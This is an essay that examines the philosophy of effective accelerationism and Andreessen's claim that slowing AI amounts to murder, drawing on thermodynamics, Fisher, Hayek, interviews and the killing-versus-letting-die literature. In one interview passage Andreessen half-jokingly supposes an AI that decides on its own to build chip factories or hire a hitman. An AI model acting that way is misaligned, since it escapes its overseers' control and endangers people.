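England's theory applies to a system, such as a sunlit pond, that sits in surroundings of constant temperature and receives energy from outside. The universe doesn't fit this description because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it supplies it with energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes this point against the founders and then considers whether their argument would work better for the Earth.

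The Earth turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury is lifeless and much smaller, but it is closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates about as much solar energy in total. A commenter replies that one can draw the boundary differently. For example, light passes through a patch of air above a field, but a tree that grew into that patch would absorb some of it. This is a fair defence of the theory as a description of small systems, but it doesn't help predict the future of civilisation, because the answer now depends on where one draws the boundary.

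Black holes contain so much entropy that everything living things produce is negligible by comparison. If the universe wanted entropy, it would want people to throw planets into black holes. Replying to a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, the post's author imagines a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and one day prevents two small black holes from merging because the merger would endanger an inhabited system. That rescue would prevent more entropy than the civilisation creates in many billions of years.

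The founders would find this absurd, and the Notes suggest why. Step 2 is about converting free energy into entropy, but by step 7 the founders are writing about converting it into "utility". A forest fire produces plenty of entropy but hardly any utility. England's equations have no term for usefulness, though people may have good reasons to want a civilisation that turns energy into useful things.

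### Variety against central control

The case for competition in step 6 does not depend on this physics. It starts from a result that the biologist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930 and called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the version the founders use, the average fitness of a population (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

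Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.2 and half has 0.8. The average is 1, and the variance is 0.04, since each half differs from the average by 0.2. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 60 per cent of the population, which raises the average to 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, an increase equal to the variance. If everyone had started with a fitness of 1, the variance would have been zero and selection would not have changed the average.

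Average fitness rises as the theorem's formula predicts only if offspring inherit whatever made their parents fit and the environment stays the same. The environment often changes, because competitors are part of it. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, but once they have all grown taller, each uses more energy on its trunk and gets no more light than before. Companies can get caught in similar races.

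A high variance isn't always a good sign either. If everyone in a population has a fitness of 1 and half of them become sterile, the average falls to 0.5 and the variance rises from zero to 0.25. The next generation contains only the offspring of the fertile half, so the average returns to 1. Average fitness has doubled in a generation, but it is no higher than it was before the sterility. Variety is valuable when some of the new variants are better than the old ones, and the theorem takes the variants as given.

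Applying the theorem to business would also require a definition of fitness. If fitness means growth or survival, a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river may be fitter than one that cleans up its waste. A law against dumping changes which factories are fit, and selection continues under the new rule.

The founders' complaint about central control resembles an argument Hayek made in the 1940s. An economy runs on knowledge scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns local circumstances that change every day, so no planning office can collect it in time. Prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without sharing it all. The Notes add that officials use crude models of how people will react to a new rule, that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. The founders think even total surveillance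 wouldn't help, because the economy is too complex for any model that humans can understand.

This is a serious argument against a ministry that assigns chips to laboratories and decides what they research. It also weighs against a licensing office whose staff must predict which designs will be useful. But many rules don't require anyone to model the economy. Officials can set a speed limit without knowing where everyone is driving. Liability leaves companies free to experiment. A duty to disclose safety plans gives outsiders some of the information the founders say officials lack. Hayek himself thought limits on working hours and on the use of poisons were compatible with competition.

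A pause is harder to judge by this standard. It suppresses variety, because nobody may try the most capable systems for a time, but it leaves companies free to compete over everything else, including safety and new uses for existing models. Officials would need to decide which systems to cover and when to lift the pause, and they might make both decisions badly. Someone who accepts step 6 should count this as a drawback of the pause, but the argument doesn't show that the drawback is always too great. The founders warn against "over-regulating", which is bad by definition, but they don't say how much regulation is too much.

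The founders' argument also assumes that one failed experiment doesn't destroy the others. When a restaurant fails, its rivals can learn from its mistakes. But if 100 companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk of a disaster that kills everyone, the chance that at least one causes it is about 63 per cent, and nobody would survive to learn from it. More competition can make things worse if advanced AI carries that kind of risk. The founders have a much stronger argument if failures stay small and local, but we can't tell from Fisher's theorem whether they will.

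Likewise, if complex systems are too unpredictable for officials to foresee the effects of a rule, they are too unpredictable for entrepreneurs to foresee the effects of a new kind of mind. The founders can reply that markets correct mistakes without foreseeing them. That is often true, but the reply again works only if people can survive the mistakes.

A footnote to the Notes describes an archipelago of "network states", online communities that would govern themselves under different rules and compete for members. By that reasoning, the founders should welcome a few states that regulate AI strictly, since the competition would test strict rules along with the others.

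### Whether anyone should follow the will of the universe

Step 8 is the first step about what people should do. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that claims about how things are don't by themselves imply how things ought to be. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of infant death, which was common for most of history but which people were right to fight. A reader of the Notes left a comment about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the ecosystem. Even an accurate account of the nitrogen cycle would give her no reason to refuse treatment.

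The founders could fill the gap with a value, and they come close when they say that people should seek new sources of energy to maintain life and intelligence. Many people would agree that these are worth maintaining. But the argument would then rest on that value, and the universe's supposed preferences would be irrelevant. Someone who wants intelligence to survive should judge faster AI by whether it makes that survival more likely, and should support a pause if it would help. This value also doesn't make each human death a grave wrong, since the founders don't mind whether future minds are biological. Andreessen would still need another premise to call delay murder.

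An accelerationist might reply that resistance is pointless because nobody can beat thermodynamics. Nobody can break its laws, but *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* argues that a person who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose whether to accelerate, the tendency toward acceleration can't be very strong. Even a tendency that wins in the end leaves room for action, just as it is worth treating a forty-year-old's pneumonia although every human body eventually decays.

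The reply makes more sense as a warning that a cautious society might lose to a reckless one. But that warning repeats Land's point about rival states, which depends on politics rather than thermodynamics.

Regulators are products of the same physics as entrepreneurs. The Notes include states among the meta-organisms that evolution has produced, and they describe hierarchies of control as part of civilisation's intelligence. If everything that dissipative adaptation produces expresses the will of the universe, then regulators express it too. Living things restrain growth all the time. A human body survives partly because it stops its cells from competing with one another, and cancer results when some of them escape that control and multiply as fast as they can.

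The founders can answer that evolution produces failures as well as successes, and that regulation is one of the failures. That may be true of particular rules, but to show it they would have to look at what those rules have done, because thermodynamics doesn't predict which institutions will last. The United States has regulated medicines at the federal level since 1906 and has remained one of the richest countries in the world. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the universe selects against regulators, though it doesn't show that drug regulation helped.

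## What Andreessen and Verdon have written and said about slowing AI

Verdon and Andreessen both want AI to advance as fast as possible. Verdon's argument starts from thermodynamics, while Andreessen writes mostly about medicine, prices and jobs. Since 2023 both have also discussed their views at length, usually with sympathetic interviewers, who sometimes asked what would change their minds.

### A gentler version, June 2023

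Four months before the manifesto, Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". He expected every child to have an infinitely patient AI tutor, and he thought generals with AI advisers would get fewer people killed. He didn't accuse anyone of killing in that essay, and he used the word "murder" only to mock the fear that robots will "decide to murder the human race". In the October manifesto, he used it to accuse people who wanted to slow AI down, many of whom had that fear.

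The essay discusses five risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen dismisses all but the last. He calls the fear of extinction a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

This dismissal supports the later murder charge, because if AI can't cause a catastrophe, there is nothing to weigh against the deaths a pause would cause. Andreessen's position therefore depends heavily on this factual claim, and he might have to change it if the claim turned out to be false.

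In margin notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs complains that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when writing about tutors and as mere code when writing about danger. Andreessen could reply that a program can behave compassionately without feeling anything. By the same reasoning, it could cause destruction without wanting to, and his comparison of AI to a toaster would no longer be reassuring.

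Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He wants to enforce existing laws against hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons, and he writes that "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use". He also wants governments to work with companies on using AI for defence, for instance against cyberattacks and disease. He would therefore accept rules about what people do with AI, including new ones, but not rules about who may build it or how fast. He says that companies should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", and that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, should face no regulatory barriers.

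Andreessen divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from an economist's account of Prohibition in the United States, which was supported both by Baptists who sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society and by bootleggers who made money selling it illegally. Andreessen says the Baptists of AI really believe it could end the world ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), while the Bootleggers are chief executives who want licences that their smaller competitors couldn't get. He argues that the Bootleggers usually win because they know what they want from the law. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to rein in the big banks, and which he thinks helped them grow.

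This is a reasonable warning about licensing, and large companies have often found rules easier to bear than small ones. But Andreessen adds that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger too. Jacobs points out that, by that standard, an investor who makes money if the rules fail is also a Bootlegger. Andreessen does say he should answer both groups' arguments on their merits. He also grants that many Baptists are sincere. Since they are trying to save lives, this makes it harder to see them as murderers four months later.

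The essay ends with a different argument for speed. Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all and borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose". This argument doesn't depend on how many patients AI will cure. It also gives no reason to reject a pause that China also observed, though Andreessen thinks nobody could enforce one without a world government monitoring every computer.

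### The murder passage

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. It has about 5,200 words and 108 statements, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and many of the statements begin with "We believe". In a section on intelligence, Andreessen (2023) writes that AI can save lives "if we let it". He compares today's medicine to the stone age and names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. Then he writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." In the next sentence he calls deaths that were "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a form of murder.

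The word "any" makes this claim broad enough to cover a worldwide ban, a six-month pause and two weeks of safety tests. The claim also doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI. A pause in training larger frontier models might delay a cure for cancer, but it wouldn't stop a company from improving the software in a self-driving car, and car crashes are Andreessen's first example.

He also doesn't say who the murderer is. It could be an official who refuses a licence, a campaigner who asked for the licensing law, or a voter who elected the law's sponsor. A company that shelves a promising medical model because another product will make more money has arguably also kept an AI from existing. He presumably doesn't mean the company, but his sentence doesn't exclude it.

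He also doesn't mention deaths that AI might cause. The reason is clear from the June essay, where he says he believes that AI can't kill everyone and that the police and better defences can deal with people who misuse it. Readers who don't share those beliefs will think he should have weighed these deaths against the ones he attributes to slowing AI.

### The machine that serves us

Andreessen explains why he trusts the process in a passage on the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to Nick Land. He argues that when technology makes a product cheaper, customers spend the money they save on other things, and entrepreneurs create new products and jobs to meet that demand. He thinks this spiral can continue forever, and he defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to make sure it does.

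Land thinks people serve the machine until it can do without them, but Andreessen writes that it "works for us" and "may be the most pro-human thing there is". He wants cheap energy and intelligence partly because they would allow many more people to live, perhaps 50 billion on Earth and more on other planets. He follows the economist Julian Simon in calling people "the ultimate resource". He took the idea of the machine from Land, but his concern for lost lives comes from an old-fashioned belief that it is good for more people to live longer, richer lives.

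Andreessen also uses the belief to answer the suspicion that he is protecting his investments. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". If so, a rule that costs AI investors a billion dollars costs everyone else about 49 billion. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, so we can't use it to work out how the benefits and harms of advanced AI will be divided. An investor also still has a strong incentive when 2 per cent is a share of a very large sum.

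### Enemies who are not bad people

A long section of the manifesto lists enemies, including stagnation, bureaucracy, central planning, monopolies, regulatory capture and "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation". Andreessen says a "demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

Yet Andreessen introduces the list by saying, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He believes resentment has led people who hold these ideas to mistaken values, and he proposes to help them out of their "labyrinth of pain". He ends by inviting everyone to join. People don't usually say that murderers are not bad people, or ask them to become allies. Murder is intentional, so the word doesn't fit if he means that decent people can cause deaths without realising it, through accident or negligence, as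 a doctor might by mistakenly prescribing a poison.

Elsewhere in the same list, he less charitably describes deceleration as part of elites' fashionable wish for "more suffering and death". If he believed that literally, the murder charge would make sense, because the decelerationists would intend the deaths. But it is an absurd description of people who asked for a pause because they feared that everyone would die.

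Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, used still stronger language in four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The lectures were off the record, but newspapers obtained recordings. Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would come to power by constantly talking about catastrophe and promising safety, then use a world government to halt science. He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI, as examples of the type. His complaint is about tyranny, so it is closer to bayeslord's fear of global surveillance than to Andreessen's concern about patients who die waiting for a cure. Unlike Andreessen, he accepts that technology could bring about Armageddon. He wants to avoid both that and tyranny, which gives him a reason to look for a middle path, even though talk of the Antichrist leaves no room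 for compromise.

### The precautionary principle

Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". He explained it in an interview with James Pethokoukis as the idea that nobody should be allowed to introduce a technology until someone proves it harmless. No one could have proved that about fire, so a society that applied the principle consistently would never have used it.

Some versions of the precautionary principle are weaker. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that scientific uncertainty should not be an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version takes costs into account and wouldn't have banned the use of fire. Andreessen also writes that people invented the principle to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German air pollution policy in the early 1970s.

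Andreessen's objection to the strict version of the precautionary principle is a good one: it covers the deaths a new technology might cause but not those it might prevent. His own statement about murder has a similar fault, because it leaves out the deaths a delay might prevent. A consistent critic of the principle would compare those with the deaths the delay might cause.

In his manifesto, Andreessen denies being a utopian and says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "constrained vision", in which people are flawed, knowledge is limited, and reformers should test their ideas and improve things gradually. He sees no conflict between profits and "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable", and he wants markets to pay for defence and basic research. Someone with this outlook should hesitate to claim that every delay to AI, whatever the reason, will cost lives.

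In place of footnotes, the manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints". Besides Jezos, bayeslord and Land, it includes Hayek, Nordhaus, Andy Warhol, the Italian futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and Ayn Rand's fictional character John Galt. Bertrand Russell is also listed, although he favoured a world government to control atomic weapons and led Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Andreessen obviously doesn't agree with everyone on the list, so his praise for the founders of e/acc doesn't show that he shares their views on biological life.

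### Early readers

Some of the first day's coverage emphasized claims other than the one about murder. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) mentioned the 50 billion people and the other planets in its headline. A day later, Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected Andreessen's description of himself. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* readily agreed with parts of the manifesto, such as the idea that progress is good, but objected to an "absolutist framing" that left no room for disagreement. Accelerationists in Land's tradition were also critical. Xenogothic discussed the manifesto for ninety minutes on a podcast and called e/acc a rebranding of faith in free markets.

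According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel, who had interviewed him earlier in 2023, published counterarguments to his views. The block is poor evidence that Andreessen refuses to debate or that his principles are non-negotiable, because he had told another interviewer that summer that he blocks people over a single tweet, unblocks them on request and treats the site as a video game.

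Pethokoukis, who said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with, told Andreessen that its line about murder had "bugged some people" who considered it extreme. Ezra Klein of the New York Times, who shares Andreessen's frustration with slow construction and excessive paperwork, called him a "reactionary futurist" in a column. Pethokoukis would have liked to work with Klein on nuclear power and housing, but after reading the column he was unsure that Klein wanted to.

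### What Andreessen says when pressed

The most revealing interview took place before the manifesto. In June 2023, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked whether he was dismissing the danger because it didn't exist, because AI was inevitable, or because governments could never find a sensible middle course. Andreessen chose the first. He said that living things are aggressive because they evolved through billions of years of conflict, while people design AI as a tool. He also thought it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to defeat every human safeguard but stupid enough to care only about paperclips. (This is an objection to the orthogonality thesis, which Land also rejects.)

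Thompson asked Andreessen what could change his mind. Andreessen said he would change it if an AI woke up one day and did "incredibly devious things" that it had decided to do for itself. His half-joking examples were an AI building its own chip factories or hiring a hitman to kill him. This is a high bar, and by the time an AI met it, it might be too late to respond. Still, Andreessen named a danger that would alarm him, and he would have had no reason to do so if he considered delay absolutely forbidden.

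He said engineers normally handle risk by building a thing, testing it, finding out what can go wrong and then working out how to contain it. Many people who want safety tests before release would agree with all of these steps, but they disagree with him about whether developers should complete them before millions of people use the product, and about who should check the results.

Thompson also asked about American efforts to keep advanced chips from China. Andreessen doubted that they would work for long, but said that if there was a way to keep China five years behind, "fair enough". These controls are meant to slow AI. If any slowing of AI causes deaths, then a five-year delay in a country of 1.4 billion people would cause a great many, and by the manifesto's standard the officials responsible would be guilty of a form of murder.

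He could defend the controls by saying that the Chinese government would use AI to oppress its own people and threaten others, so slowing China's progress does more good than harm. That may well be right, but it means that a large enough danger can justify delay, and someone who fears an AI catastrophe can argue for a pause in the same way. Andreessen made the remark four months before the manifesto, so he may have become stricter in between. But the manifesto also calls for America and its allies to be technologically stronger than their autocratic rivals, and he makes no exception there for Chinese patients.

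After the manifesto came out, Pethokoukis asked Andreessen in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* to defend the murder line. Andreessen began with nuclear power. Richard Nixon had wanted a thousand new reactors, but the United States also set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Andreessen said approved no new plant for 40 years. (It approved two reactors in Georgia in 2012, the first since 1978.) Meanwhile, millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned at home. Andreessen said these deaths are real even though we don't see them. He argued that medical advances are likewise "not taking place today because we are trying to hold back AI", and he considered the resulting deaths "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

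He therefore repeated the charge, this time comparing a death from smoke to a death from a bullet. But someone can agree that the two deaths are equally bad without thinking that anyone committed murder. The example also shows how hard it can be to connect a regulator to a victim. A family cooks over a wood fire because it is poor and the power grid doesn't reach its village, and American reactors might not have changed either fact.

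Earlier in the same interview he cited Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who urged people to consider the unseen effects of a policy along with the seen ones, and said that lost progress is an opportunity cost, "which is a form of cost". So "a form of murder" may be a similar expression, meant to make readers count deaths they would otherwise overlook. He also complained that officials were delaying a SpaceX rocket to protect birds when "there was no vote that we're going to make that tradeoff". If a vote would have made the delay more acceptable to him, he objects partly to who decides.

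Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he writes when he reaches "a boiling point" and that he had "amped up the feeling" in the manifesto to inspire young people to start companies. He would consider it worthwhile if it reached another dozen Elon Musks. Still, he apparently believed what he was saying. On AI, he conceded that "all new technologies bring risks" and that people should mitigate them, but he did not propose a rule for doing so. He described the British government's AI Safety Summit as part of an attempt by big companies to capture regulators.

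Andreessen's firm has continued to promote the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation in which the two partners answer listeners' questions about it. In August 2025 the firm also posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), an episode of the philosophy podcast Hermitix. In it, Andreessen discusses e/acc's roots in thermodynamics and compares the fear of AI to the fear of nuclear power, his favourite example in all these interviews.

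By the summer of 2026 Andreessen had a government role. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an event page from a Washington think tank, lists him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) According to the summary his firm published with Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he warns that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, and come from regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure. A government can remove such obstacles one at a time, so complaints about them suit an adviser better than accusations of killing. The summary is only weak evidence that he has dropped the murder charge, since a firm has little reason to use that word when writing for policymakers.

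### What Verdon says when pressed

In December 2023, soon after Forbes revealed his name, Verdon explained e/acc to the podcaster Lex Fridman and said he didn't think "stagnation or slowing down is actually an option" (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). His reasons were that civilisation naturally tends to grow and that people cooperate more when there is more to share. Someone who believes this will expect a slowdown to make people poorer and more quarrelsome, but need not think that slowing AI is murder.

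Verdon mainly accused AI companies of using fear of catastrophe to obtain rules that would protect them from competitors. Andreessen had made the same point about Bootleggers. Verdon added that pessimism is dangerous in itself because it is "hyperstitious", a word from Land's circle for ideas that make themselves come true. He argued that if enough people expect the future to be worse, they stop building, and it gets worse. He said he had therefore felt a responsibility to create a movement of "viral optimism".

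Early in 2024, Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. When Leahy pressed him on the need for regulation, he stressed the dangers of too many laws and too much central control, as he had in e/acc's founding text.

Verdon made a similar argument in July 2026, when he told Hsu that he asks worried people whether they have an anxiety disorder. He compared them to someone who sees a water bottle at the edge of a table and can't bear not knowing whether it will fall. In his view, they want to shut AI down because they prefer an outcome they can control to a better one they can't predict. The comparison doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous, and people with an anxiety disorder can be right about a danger.

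Verdon also spoke of the "opportunity cost" of "killing AI in the womb", because a technology that improves itself and produces other technologies could bring benefits too large to estimate. Like Andreessen, he uses the language of killing, but the victim in his metaphor is the AI, whereas Andreessen means the patients who would have lived.

Verdon does want to prevent some kinds of AI development. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a gap in AI power so large that one company or country can predict and dominate all the others. He accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of being obsessed with building a "singleton", a single AI more powerful than any other, which he said would hurt everyone. He wants laboratories and the state to stay separate, and he favours open-source AI as an imperfect way to spread capabilities. When he mentioned Anthropic's recent troubles with the US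 administration over its models Fable and Mythos, he blamed the company for training them on cyberattacks and did not accuse the administration of causing deaths.

Verdon seems to want speed with widely shared power, and to care more about sharing power where the two conflict. Someone who cared only about speed would have to welcome the singleton if it arrived soonest. His position leaves some room for agreement with people who want to slow down the most powerful laboratories, though few of them want to publish the most capable models for anyone to download. He also said he hoped to move from opposing the "doomers" to some kind of synthesis with them, and that he wanted them to challenge him.

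### Whose lives count

Verdon's theory of value doesn't obviously include the premise behind the murder charge, that each human death is a grave wrong. He told Hsu that he wanted a "substrate-agnostic morality", meaning one that applies equally to minds that run on neurons and minds that run on silicon. When critics ask why he is willing to risk so much suffering, he replies that suffering isn't even objective "from a physics standpoint". He prefers to measure a civilisation's progress by how much free energy it captures and how long it lasts.

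A rough calculation shows how far this is from Andreessen's concern. Humanity uses about 2.4 kilowatts per person, so a large data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much energy as about 400,000 people. Judged by energy alone, building it would be as great an achievement as saving 400,000 lives, and saving a poor villager who uses very little energy would hardly count. Verdon could object that he also cares about how long civilisation persists, but civilisation can persist through millions of deaths, as it always has.

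Andreessen also values energy, and wants to increase everyone's use of it a thousandfold, but he values it as a means, for a reason that Verdon's measure leaves out: "the more people we can have, and the better everyone's lives can be". He may be wrong about whether AI will save lives, or about who is to blame for a delay, but the deaths he writes about are bad by his own values.

Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to someone who accepts that smarter beings may replace humans but says that nothing could compensate for humans going away. Verdon replied that wanting your own kind to continue is a bias that evolution selected for, and that one should step back and look at the whole. He expects some people to stay as they are and gradually die out, others to change their genes or merge with machines, and purely artificial beings to exist as well. He said he was "at peace with all these paths".

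This attitude is compatible with concern for human life. Parents can accept that their distant descendants will be very different from them, perhaps not even human, and still call an ambulance when their child is ill. Similarly, someone could be content for people to give way to machines over many generations and still think it terrible for anyone alive today to die for lack of a cure. Verdon may feel this way. He told Hsu that AI could save and extend lives, that he wanted to avoid a war between humans and machines, and that people should avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future.

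But these remarks rely on ordinary moral beliefs that he can't derive from thermodynamics, and he had just told Hsu that suffering isn't an objective quantity. If he appeals to those beliefs, he also has to apply them to the risks of AI, because people who matter enough to make delaying a cure a grave wrong matter just as much if AI developed in haste kills them.

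## Whether preventing a life-saving technology is a kind of killing

In the manifesto, Andreessen calls these deaths murder without arguing for it. An argument would need four premises:

1. A particular AI would have saved certain people.
2. Someone kept that AI from existing, so those people died.
3. Preventing a rescue is a way of killing the people it would have saved.
4. Nobody had a good enough reason for this killing, and whoever did it is to blame.

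Murder is unjustified and culpable killing, so he would be right if all four premises were true. He needs the last one because killing an attacker in self-defence isn't murder.

When the manifesto came out, Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people were, but many wanted to pause the training of general-purpose models, which scientists also use. Suppose a pause unintentionally delays a cure, and patients die waiting for it. Philosophers have argued for nearly sixty years about whether causing deaths like this is killing, mostly using examples about trams and drowning swimmers.

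### Killing, letting die and moving a net

Most people think it is worse to send poisoned food to a starving village than to send nothing, although people die in both cases. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) explained this by distinguishing negative duties (not to harm people) from positive duties (to help them), and argued that negative duties are usually stricter. If one patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a drug and five others need a fifth of it each, the doctors may save the five and let the one die, but they may not kill a man to make a life-saving serum from his body.

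In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot later described the difference as one between starting a sequence of events that leads to a death and allowing one to run its course. A poisoner starts such a sequence, while someone who walks past a drowning stranger allows one to continue. The passerby may be a terrible person but has not killed anyone.

A regulator who delays a cancer cure didn't cause the cancer, but she did more than fail to help, because she stopped someone else from helping. In 1967, Foot noted that people sometimes allow things to happen by removing an obstacle, as when someone pulls out a plug and lets the water run away. She called this enabling and mostly set it aside.

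McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) considers when withdrawing aid is killing and when it is letting die. In his best-known example, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has placed below. If the man's enemy drags the net away, McMahan thinks the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter only lets him die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan's test counts removing protection as letting die, rather than killing, only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either still needed something from that person or hadn't started to work.

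One reply is that we call the enemy a killer only because he is malicious. Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, answers with the case of a man who moves the net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. She thinks he merely lets the jumper die if the net is his own, but fatally harms the jumper if the net belongs to the jumper. His motive is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from who owns the net.

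Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing a rescue is a separate category from killing and letting die. He thinks it harms the victim, which merely letting him die doesn't, but is usually no worse than letting him die. He thinks it is worse when the means of rescue don't belong to the person who interferes. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a third category, enabling a death, which they place between killing and letting die. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling a death than to avoid merely allowing one, and still more to avoid killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry and two colleagues found in experiments that ordinary people also treat removing a barrier to harm as a separate category.

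Andreessen can therefore cite McMahan for the premise that preventing a rescue is killing, but he can't treat it as obvious. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, think McMahan's test tacitly relies on moral judgements, since it depends on which resources "properly belong" to whom. They suggest asking instead what would have happened if the person had made no decision, perhaps because he was unconscious. By this test, the firefighter causes the jumper's death too. They accept such results because they don't believe killing is harder to justify than letting die.

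This creates a problem for anyone who argues from "killing" to "murder". If "killing" is a neutral description, it leaves open whether the regulator did anything wrong, and if it already implies wrongdoing, the accuser has assumed what he needed to prove. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues suggest that people's moral views influence whether they describe conduct as doing harm or allowing it. Someone who already disapproves of regulators will therefore probably find it easier to see them as killers.

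Some philosophers reject the moral distinction between killing and letting die. James Rachels imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another who means to do so but finds the boy already drowning and watches. The second man seems just as bad. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels concluded that letting people die is as bad as killing them. If he is right, it doesn't matter whether preventing a rescue counts as killing, which helps Andreessen's argument. But it would also mean that everyone who could give to famine relief and doesn't is doing something as bad as killing.

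Foot replied that failing to save the boy is a dreadful wrong because we owe children special care, but that it is a different kind of wrong from killing him, and it doesn't follow that the two kinds are equally bad in every case. McMahan had doubts about the distinction despite his careful test for it. In a passage collected in *doing and allowing*, he doubted that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life. In his summary of the 1993 article, he wrote that the intuitions behind the distinction may be "not so well grounded as one could wish".

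### A blocked road and an untested vehicle

Suppose five people are stranded on a sandbank and the tide is coming in. A rescuer sets off in her jeep, but a man parks his lorry across the only road because he stands to inherit from one of the five. All five drown. The heir didn't make the tide come in, but most people would call him a murderer. The rescue would have succeeded, the jeep wasn't his, and he wanted someone to die. If he had merely refused to lend the rescuer a jeep of his own, he would be despicable, but fewer people would call him a murderer.

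Suppose the only available vehicle is a huge, untested amphibious truck, and the road runs through a crowded market. A warden makes the driver stop for ten minutes to check the brakes, and the five people drown. She has done much the same thing as the heir, and the truck isn't hers either. By McMahan's test, both seem to have killed the five, but the warden stopped the truck to keep it from running over people in the market.

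Foot thought that a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may not run over a man trapped on the narrow road ahead. If so, a passer-by who takes the driver's keys to protect the trapped man doesn't murder the five, because they had no right to a rescue that would kill him. Foot also thought that a hospital may not make a gas to save five patients if making it would release deadly fumes into another patient's room, even though the staff wouldn't want that patient to die.

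The market is a harder case because the truck may not hit anyone. We want ambulances to hurry even though they endanger pedestrians every day. The warden could not justify stopping the truck over a one-in-a-million chance of brake failure, or letting it through if the brakes had failed in two of the last three trials. For risks in between, a fair judgment would depend on what she knew, how long the check took, and whether she could have cleared the market instead.

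Even if the brakes turn out to be perfect, the warden may have been right to check them, because she had to decide before she knew. But if she then keeps the truck for another hour to finish her paperwork, she is no longer protecting anybody, and we should judge her much more harshly.

Finally, suppose the truck carries enough explosives to destroy both the whole town and the sandbank. The check now protects the stranded people as well. Some of them may still want to take the chance, since they will drown otherwise, but the people in the market haven't agreed to it.

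### From the warden to the regulator

An AI model usually belongs to the company that builds it, so a regulator who blocks a life-saving model is interfering with someone else's attempt to save lives. McMahan and Hanser would both count this against the regulator. They would judge a company less harshly for dropping its own medical model to build something more profitable, because it is only withholding its own help. This distinction gives Andreessen a principled reason to accuse regulators and not companies, though he doesn't mention it.

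But owning a truck doesn't entitle anyone to drive it through a crowd. And an official who enforces a safety law differs from a thief who steals a net because she acts for the public, which includes both the patients and the people the AI might endanger. Her office alone doesn't justify her actions, though, because if a government has a special duty to protect its citizens, it also has one not to harm them.

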